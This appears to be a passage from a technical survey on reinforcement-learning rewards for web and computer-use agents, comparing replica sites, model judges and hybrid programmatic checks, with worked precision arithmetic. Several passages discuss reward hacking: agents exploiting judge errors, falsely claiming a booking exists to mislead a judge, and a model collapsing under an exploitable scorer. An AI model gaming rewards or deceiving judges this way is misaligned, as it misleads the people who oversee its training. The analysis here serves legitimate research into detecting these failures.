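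VeriEnv came close to that second design when it trained an agent on copies of WebArena's sites and tested it on the originals. Because the originals are self-hosted, they don't block the agent and the tasks don't expire. A researcher could easily measure the gap by also scoring the agent on the copies with the same tasks. But WebArena's own sites are frozen and have no pop-ups, so the gap would reflect only errors in copying.

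A single figure for the gap does not show what causes it. To find the cause, a trainer could change one feature of a replica at a time, such as the number of products or the presence of pop-ups, train an agent on each version, and compare the agents' scores on live sites. *StressWeb* (2026) applies a related method to testing, introducing controlled disturbances into web environments to find out when agents become unreliable. Testing this way takes much less compute than a series of training runs and could show which disturbances are worth including in training.

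### Narrowing the gap

Using real data, such as the Airbnb listings in Echoverse, is the most direct way to fix thin catalogues and implausible records. Yuan and colleagues have a coding agent collect product information, news text and images from real sites before it builds a page. *WebHarbor* uses images downloaded from the original site or similar ones found elsewhere. It also requires the computer-use agent to sign in through the login page in 1,117 of its 3,518 tasks, a step that REAL skips.

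Volunteers reviewed each of the 153 sites in two or three rounds of one to two hours each, or about 300 to 900 hours in total. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on these sites performed about as well on live benchmarks as the leading open agents. This is encouraging, but measuring how much the reviews contributed would require a comparison with training on unreviewed copies of the same sites.

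Disturbances are easier to add. In WebForge, a coding agent inserts pop-up advertisements, cookie dialogs and delays after the site is finished. For training, these should vary between tasks, or the agent may learn to begin every episode by clicking the corner where the pop-up always appears. They should stay the same across attempts at one task, or an attempt could earn a higher reward just because its pages loaded faster.

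Dates can vary in the same way. A trainer could move the replica's calendar forward between tasks and rerun the queries that supply the expected answers. *TimeWarp* (2026) prepares agents for redesigned sites by providing several versions of the same websites. People write and refine a plan for each task on one version, then a stronger agent uses the plan to record episodes on the others. The recordings show the same task carried out through different pages, much as Echoverse's training examples show the same date selected on different calendars.

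Some features of the live web are too numerous to add to replicas one by one, so it makes sense to train an agent mostly on replicas and then, for a shorter period, on live sites with real search results, advertisements and delays. Microsoft's earlier Fara agents learned from both live and synthetic sites, but Pandya and colleagues note that those results came from a mixed system, so they do not show what each source contributed. A useful experiment would train three agents for the same number of episodes, one only on replicas, one only on live sites and one on replicas followed by live sites.

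The live stage would bring back the problems that replicas were meant to solve, including rewards from a model judge. A short stage would limit the number of false successes, and people could review a good share of the rewarded episodes. The stage should also include some replica tasks, because an agent trained only on lookup tasks in its last weeks may get worse at bookings and forms.

*Weblica* caches pages from real sites, saving them and serving the copies during training, to avoid the time-outs and bot detection that disrupt live runs. The agent sees real layouts and content, but a saved page can't process an order, and a search works only if its results were saved too. Caching therefore suits tasks that look up information, but an agent still needs a working replica to practise tasks that change something on the site.

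## Combining partial checks with model judges

Suppose the user of the holiday rental site asks for more: "Book the Lake Cabin for two guests from 3 to 5 March, and send the host a friendly message saying that we'll arrive late." Code can check the booking, the payment and whether the host received a message. It can't easily check whether the message is friendly or mentions the late arrival, because there are many ways to write it. The programmatic check is therefore partial, and a trainer who wants to reward the whole task needs a model judge for the rest. A reward that combines the two is called a hybrid reward.

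### Why a full check is often unavailable

Matters of taste, like free text, are hard to check with code. No database field records whether a cabin looks cosy. Other tasks have several valid results. If a user wants a table at a good Italian restaurant on Friday evening, dozens of bookings could be right, and a check that stores only one of them will reject the others. A programmer can instead write a condition, such as Italian food and a time between six and nine, but whether the restaurant is good is still a matter of opinion.

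Better evidence doesn't always settle such questions. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), the task was to insert an image of a given size at the top left of a slide. The judge opened the file and confirmed that the image and its size were exactly right, but scored the result 0.67 because the vertical position was off by 1 cm, an error many users would have accepted.

Sometimes a programmatic check is possible but would take too much work to write. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) used a model judge because its tasks were too varied to write a state check for each one. One of the two judges it considered agreed with people only 76.6% of the time.

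### The check as a veto

In the simplest hybrid, the judge reads the whole episode, and the agent earns the reward only if the judge accepts it and the partial check passes. In the cabin task, a judge might accept a confirmation page for a booking from 4 to 6 March, but the check would reject it because the dates are wrong.

Let s be the share of the judge's false successes that the check catches. If the check never rejects a real success, the share of failures that earn the reward falls from f to (1 − s)f, and:

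reward precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − s)f)

The scorer from the first section accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If it judges 1,000 episodes from an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, it rewards 90 successes and 90 failures, so its precision is 50%. Adding a check that catches 60% of the false successes removes 54 of them and raises precision to about 71%. To reach 90% precision, the check would have to catch about 89% of the false successes.

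In practice, checks also reject some correct work. Among the real successes that the judge accepts, let w be the share that the check rejects. If w is 20%, similar to the rate in the WebArena-Lite audit, the agent earns 72 deserved rewards and 36 undeserved ones, and precision is 67%. The veto improves precision as long as w is smaller than s.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from failures as well as successes, so precision isn't the only thing that matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of scoring errors, mostly in mathematics and coding. When the errors are random, the strength of the training signal depends on t − f, the gap between the average reward for a success and for a failure. For the judge alone, this gap is 0.80. The veto widens it to 0.86 if w is zero, but narrows it to 0.68 if w is 20%. In this example, the gap widens only if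 w is below about 7%. The veto can therefore weaken the training signal even when it makes the rewards more trustworthy.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the first section's formula, can offset the loss. Gupta and Joshi report conflicting advice on whether to favour precision or the size of the gap. They also report that, for the same gap, false successes do more harm than false failures, which is a reason to accept a somewhat weaker signal.

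Published values of s are scarce, but one experiment suggests it can be very low. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Coding models wrote 603 checks for office tasks, and every check gave full marks to the reference answer. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the checks failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by at most 10.7%. For this kind of mistake, a veto based on the overall result would have an s of zero. A veto triggered by any failed item would have caught 13 of the 38 errors, or 34%.

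The value of s can also fall during training. Suppose 54 of the judge's 90 false successes have a wrong booking, and 36 have the right booking but a message that never mentions the late arrival. The veto blocks the wrong bookings, so training discourages them. The poor messages earn the full reward, and if they are easier to write than good ones, the agent will write more of them. Later, 9 false successes might have wrong bookings and 81 might have poor messages. The check would then catch only 10% of the false successes, and precision would fall back to 53% with the same check and judge.

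A fall in s can also be harmless. If wrong bookings drop from 54 to 6 and poor messages stay at 36, s falls to 14%, but the agent still earns the same 36 undeserved rewards. A better measure to monitor is (1 − s)f, the share of all episodes that fail but still earn the reward, which people can estimate by reading a sample of episodes.

### When either one is enough

Some trainers give the reward if either the programmatic check or the model judge accepts the answer. This makes sense when a strict check often rejects good answers because of their format. For example, in one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, code that compares mathematical answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A system called TinyV asks a small model for a second opinion only when the code rejects an answer. This improved the trained models by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6%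 longer. Its developers did not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

This rule can't reduce false successes, because every failure gets two chances to earn the reward. If the check accepts a share c of failures, the judge accepts a share f, and their mistakes are independent, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − c)(1 − f)

With c at 5% and f at 10%, the result is 14.5%. If the mistakes overlap completely, the combined rate is 10%, the larger of the two. The combined rate is never lower than either scorer's own rate.

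With a partial check, the rule works very badly. The cabin check passes any episode with the right booking and some message to the host, whatever the message says. Suppose it passes every real success and 40% of failures. The table compares the possible rules over 1,000 episodes, for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time:

| Rule | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Reward precision |
|---|---|---|---|
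| Judge alone | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Judge and check must both accept | 90 | 36 | 71% |
| The same, but the check rejects 20% of real successes | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| The same as the second row, after s has fallen to 10% | 90 | 81 | 53% |
| Either the judge or the check is enough | 100 | 414 | 19% |

Having a model judge review attempts that the code rejects is safer when the code check is strict and the agent already succeeds often. If the code accepts 80% of successes and no failures, an agent with a 10% success rate earns 98 deserved rewards and 90 undeserved ones. At a 50% success rate, it earns 490 deserved rewards and 50 undeserved ones.

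### Showing the judge what changed in the database

A trainer can also give the judge the evidence that a check would use and let the judge make the final decision. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with Agent World Model, a system that generated 1,000 applications with their own databases. Its agents call functions instead of clicking through pages.

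For each task, a language model writes a program that compares the database before and after the episode, along with a description of what counts as success or failure. GPT-5 reads the program's output and the record of the episode, then chooses one of four verdicts. "Completed" earns a reward of 1, "partially completed" earns 0.1, and "agent error" and "environment error" both earn 0. A badly formed function call ends the episode immediately with a reward of −1.

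Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that using code alone to check success is too fragile, because stored data doesn't always show whether a task succeeded and generated applications sometimes misbehave. In one example, an agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. Code that checked for a change would have reported a failure. The record of the agent's function calls suggested that the request had succeeded without any change being needed, so the model judge accepted it. In another example, an agent created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to the duplicate. Its function calls succeeded, so the record looked fine, but the database showed that the real event had not changed.

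A strict veto would have given the right result for the duplicate event but the wrong one for the routine. But if the judge can overrule the database check, an agent could mislead it. An agent that does nothing and falsely claims that the cabin booking already exists would also leave the database unchanged, and the judge would have to detect the false claim.

To compare rewards, the researchers trained models of three sizes with the judge alone, with code alone and with the judge reading the code's output. They tested the agents on benchmarks unrelated to the training applications, including BFCLv3, which tests function calling, and τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench.

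| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Judge alone | Code alone | Judge with database evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| | 8 billion | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| | 14 billion | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| | 8 billion | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

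The combined reward was best in all six rows. When trained with either scorer alone, the largest model did worse on τ²-bench than before training. This is good evidence that a combined reward can train better agents than either of its parts.

The comparison is weaker evidence about false successes, because the researchers measured the agents' later scores, not how often each reward counted a failure as a success. The benefit may have come mostly from fewer false failures, which were their main complaint about code. The code-only reward also gave no partial credit, so the rewards differed in more than the source of the verdict. The researchers write that code alone did better than the judge alone, but the judge alone was ahead in eight of twelve comparisons across all their benchmarks.

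They also had three models judge each of 100 episodes five times. GPT-5.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 9.2% of the episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18% and Qwen3.5 on 23.7%. The test did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. Judging cost only about $1.80 for a training step with up to 1,024 episodes.

A judge can also use evidence from outside the final database. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) give the judge a weighted checklist and facts from the scripts that set up each task, which the agent can't see. For a task with a medical scan, for instance, these facts include the tumour's correct location. This is useful when the result is an image or a report that code can't easily compare with a stored value.

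If the trainer can't read an application's data, the judge can inspect the application after the agent stops. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a judge with only a recording can't check a hidden setting. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that letting the judge run read-only tests raised its accuracy on a desktop benchmark from 84.7% to 92.9%.

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop, while a second model operates the application. For example, if every slide in a presentation needs notes, the judge can stop after finding one without them. Its verdicts matched programmatic checks on 82% of desktop episodes but only 63% of WebArena episodes. Using the verdicts as a training reward raised the share of tasks an agent could solve within four attempts by 3.2 points, or about nine of 280 tasks.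 On a replica, a database query gets the same evidence more simply and without the risk of changing the data.

### An outcome check plus a judge of each step

In Echoverse, the two scorers reward different things. The outcome reward is 1 or 0 for the whole episode and comes from the comparison with the database. The step reward is 1 or 0 for each action and comes from a model judge. Pandya and colleagues add them with equal weight:

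reward for an action = outcome reward + 1.0 × step reward

They added the step reward because a single verdict at the end of a 50-turn episode gives the agent little guidance on which actions helped. GPT-4.1 receives the screenshot from before the action, with the click target marked. It gives 1 if the action clearly had an effect and the next action builds on it, and 0 for repeated actions, errors, loops, aimless scrolling and stopping too early. It is instructed to compare screenshots and ignore the agent's own account.

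Several rules limit the step judge's influence. If the outcome is wrong, the last action gets no step reward. An agent that stops with the wrong outcome also loses 0.1. The step reward applies only in training, not to the test score.

The trainer compares each action's reward with the mean over all actions in the eight attempts at the task, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed, all are equally long, and 70% of the actions in each are useful. Ignoring the special rules for the last action, the mean reward is 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95, and the advantages are:

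| Action | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful action in a successful episode | 2 | +1.05 | +0.75 |
| Wasted action in a successful episode | 1 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| Useful action in a failed episode | 1 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Wasted action in a failed episode | 0 | −0.95 | −0.25 |

The step reward stops training from reinforcing wasted clicks just because the episode succeeded. But the step judge scores actions on whether they have an effect, and wrong actions can have effects too. If the agent picks 4 March instead of 3 March and continues with the booking, that click will probably score 1. In a failed episode, the click's advantage is then +0.05 instead of −0.25. Picking the right date in a successful episode still has a much higher advantage, +1.05, but training no longer directly discourages picking the wrong one.

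Pandya and colleagues also filtered the tasks by having the starting model attempt each one four times and keeping only those it completed one to three times. If the model completes a task half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures, compared with only 34% if it completes the task 5% of the time.

When all eight attempts have the same outcome, the outcome reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, but the step reward still differs between actions. If all eight failed, the agent would learn only from the step judge's scores. The filter saves computing and also reduces the number of groups where this happens.

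Research in mathematics suggests that this protection matters. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model rewarded by a judge of its reasoning steps fell from 71% to 31% on school-level problems. The study avoided this problem by using the step judge only when every attempt had failed. Echoverse uses its step judge on every attempt but always adds an outcome reward, so its risk is probably smaller.

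The run covered five applications: banking, code hosting, a forum, lodging and music streaming. On 125 held-out tasks, 25 from each application, the agent's score rose from 58.8% to 68.0% after 50 updates, a gain of 11 or 12 tasks. If the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain would be about −3 to +21 points, but testing both versions on the same tasks probably makes the real uncertainty smaller.

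The step reward doesn't affect this score, but GPT-4.1 still makes the final comparison with the reference, as it does in training. The agent could therefore score higher on the test by learning to give answers that GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts, such as a long list of prices that includes the right one. A stricter check written in code, or human review of the 125 episodes, would show whether this happened.

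Pandya and colleagues report no ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes) that separates the two rewards. The improvement could have come from the outcome reward alone, with the step judge adding nothing or even doing harm. Running the same training with only the outcome reward would show whether the step judge helped. They also report no live-site results for the agent after reinforcement learning.

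### Scoring process and outcome separately

Rosset and colleagues separate process from outcome for a different reason. On a live site, an agent can do everything right and still fail. If it finds the right product but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart, their Universal Verifier gives it full marks for process and 0 for outcome.

The process score is the fraction of available rubric points the agent earns. The agent loses points for choosing the wrong product, inventing facts or giving up after one attempt, but not for sold-out rooms or CAPTCHAs. The outcome score depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

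The process and outcome scores can differ widely. On 298 Online-Mind2Web episodes by Fara-7B, an earlier Microsoft agent, 25.8% passed on process and 15.8% on outcome. If a trainer rewarded every episode that passed on process, at least 39% of the rewards would go to episodes that the verifier scored as failures on outcome.

Process is also harder to judge than outcome. On the 106 Online-Mind2Web episodes with human labels, the verifier accepted 20% of process failures, compared with 8% of outcome failures. People disagreed more about process. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.36 to 0.45 on process and 0.53 to 0.57 on outcome.

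Rosset and colleagues credit their verifier's low error rates to its whole design, so their results don't show how much separating the process score from the outcome contributes. They also didn't train an agent with the verifier. For training, the outcome should decide whether an episode succeeded, and the process score can help find out why it failed. That diagnosis matters less on a working replica, because fewer things outside the agent's control go wrong.

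Some of their other findings apply to any hybrid reward. A model should write the rubric before it sees the episode, or it may tailor the criteria to what the agent did. Models also tend to add requirements the user never mentioned. A rubric can't list every unwanted action, so the verifier checks separately for side effects, such as buying a warranty along with a product. On a replica, the state diff would list these changes. Having a judge check the diff for harmful changes would fix a weakness in Echoverse's grading, which allows any extra change.

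### A judge only where no check exists

In the veto design, the judge assesses the whole task, including the parts that code can check. A trainer can instead divide the requirements between code and the judge. Shi and colleagues start with a human-written rubric, turn every item that code can test reliably into a programmatic check, and leave the rest to a judge. REAL does something similar for tasks that require the agent both to change something on the site and to answer a question.

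In the cabin task, code would test the booking, the payment and the recipient of the message. The judge would see only the message and decide whether it says in a friendly way that the guests will arrive late. Suppose the code makes no mistakes and catches 60% of the agent's 900 failures. The other 360 reach the judge. If it accepts 10% of them, 36 earn the reward, the same number as with the veto. But the judge now has an easier question to answer, so it may accept fewer. If it accepts only 5%, 18 failures earn the reward and precision rises to 83%. The trainer also saves money, because the judge runs on only 460 of the 1,000 episodes.

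Code is especially useful for checking exact requirements such as counts and amounts. When Shi and colleagues scored three identical copies of one piece of work, their model judge gave them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the code gave all three the same score.

The judge's input must also include the part of the work it is grading. In another of their tests, the software that prepared a financial memo for the judge left out the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct, although it also wrote that it could not verify them.

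How the trainer combines the items matters too. If the reward is an average of 20 equally weighted items, a booking with the wrong date can still earn 0.95. Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates for essential facts, combined with graded scores for the rest. One simple version is:

reward = gate × average score on the other items

The gate is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets the date wrong therefore scores 0, while one that makes the right booking can still score higher by writing a better message.

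### Correcting for the errors that remain

A trainer who knows a hybrid's error rates can adjust the rewards with the correction that Sumyk and Kosovan use, described in the first section. For a veto with t at 90% and f at 4%, an accepted episode gets about 1.12 and a rejected one about −0.05, so the average reward for a failure is zero. If training then shifts the agent's mistakes to the unchecked part and f rises to 9%, that average rises to about 0.06. The trainer therefore has to label new episodes and update the correction as the agent changes.

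The correction's benefit has varied even without a hybrid. It added 5.1 points when Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system, but only about 1.6 points when they trained one agent for all three.

Gupta and Joshi use a small model to estimate how often the scoring code rejects correct answers. The code still supplies the reward, but the model rechecks about 10% of the answers that the code rejects, and the trainer uses the resulting estimate to adjust the updates. This raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the code's mistakes depended on the format of the answer, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with ordinary scorers. The trainer makes the adjustment after the group comparison, which would otherwise cancel it.

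This method addresses false failures. It didn't work when the stored answers contained the same kinds of mistakes that the model typically makes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that an agent can learn to exploit.

### Do hybrids fix false successes?

Hybrids can prevent some false successes, but none of these designs prevents all of them. Whether a hybrid prevents a particular false success depends on where the agent made its mistake and which scorer determines the final score.

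If a mistake breaks a requirement that code tests correctly, a veto or gate stops the agent from earning the reward, however convincing its final message is. A judge that sees the database evidence will probably catch the mistake too, but the agent's message can still lead it to the wrong verdict.

The hybrid is only as good as its judge when the mistake is in the part the check doesn't cover. For example, a perfect check of the cabin booking can't detect a rude message to the host. The hybrid is also no better than its judge when the check and the judge share a misunderstanding, which can happen if the same model writes the check and judges the episodes.

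The effect of a faulty check depends on how its result is combined with the judge's. If the check can veto the judge, a check with the wrong stored answer rejects correct work. If passing either one is enough, a check that is too lenient rewards failures that the judge would have rejected.

Even a good hybrid can give a weak agent mostly undeserved rewards. With the 60% veto, an agent that succeeds 2% of the time would receive 18 deserved rewards and about 39 undeserved ones in 1,000 episodes, so only 31% of its rewards would be deserved. Easier tasks or some initial imitation training would help more than another scorer.

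These improvements may be temporary, because reinforcement learning may train agents to exploit whatever errors the combined checks still miss. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment that is good evidence for this concern. Researchers made a scorer accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct scorer. An agent that earns the full reward for sending the host a meaningless message has a similar incentive.

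But agents don't exploit every weakness in a grader. When the faulty rule in the arithmetic experiment worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Combining code checks with a model judge also narrows the search for loopholes. If code reliably tests the booking and the payment, people can concentrate on reading the messages.

Finding a loophole isn't enough, though. In the same set of experiments, a perfect scorer had to supply the reward at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded pattern. If reviewers find the agent sending meaningless messages, the trainer should fix the reward and go back to a version of the agent from before this began.
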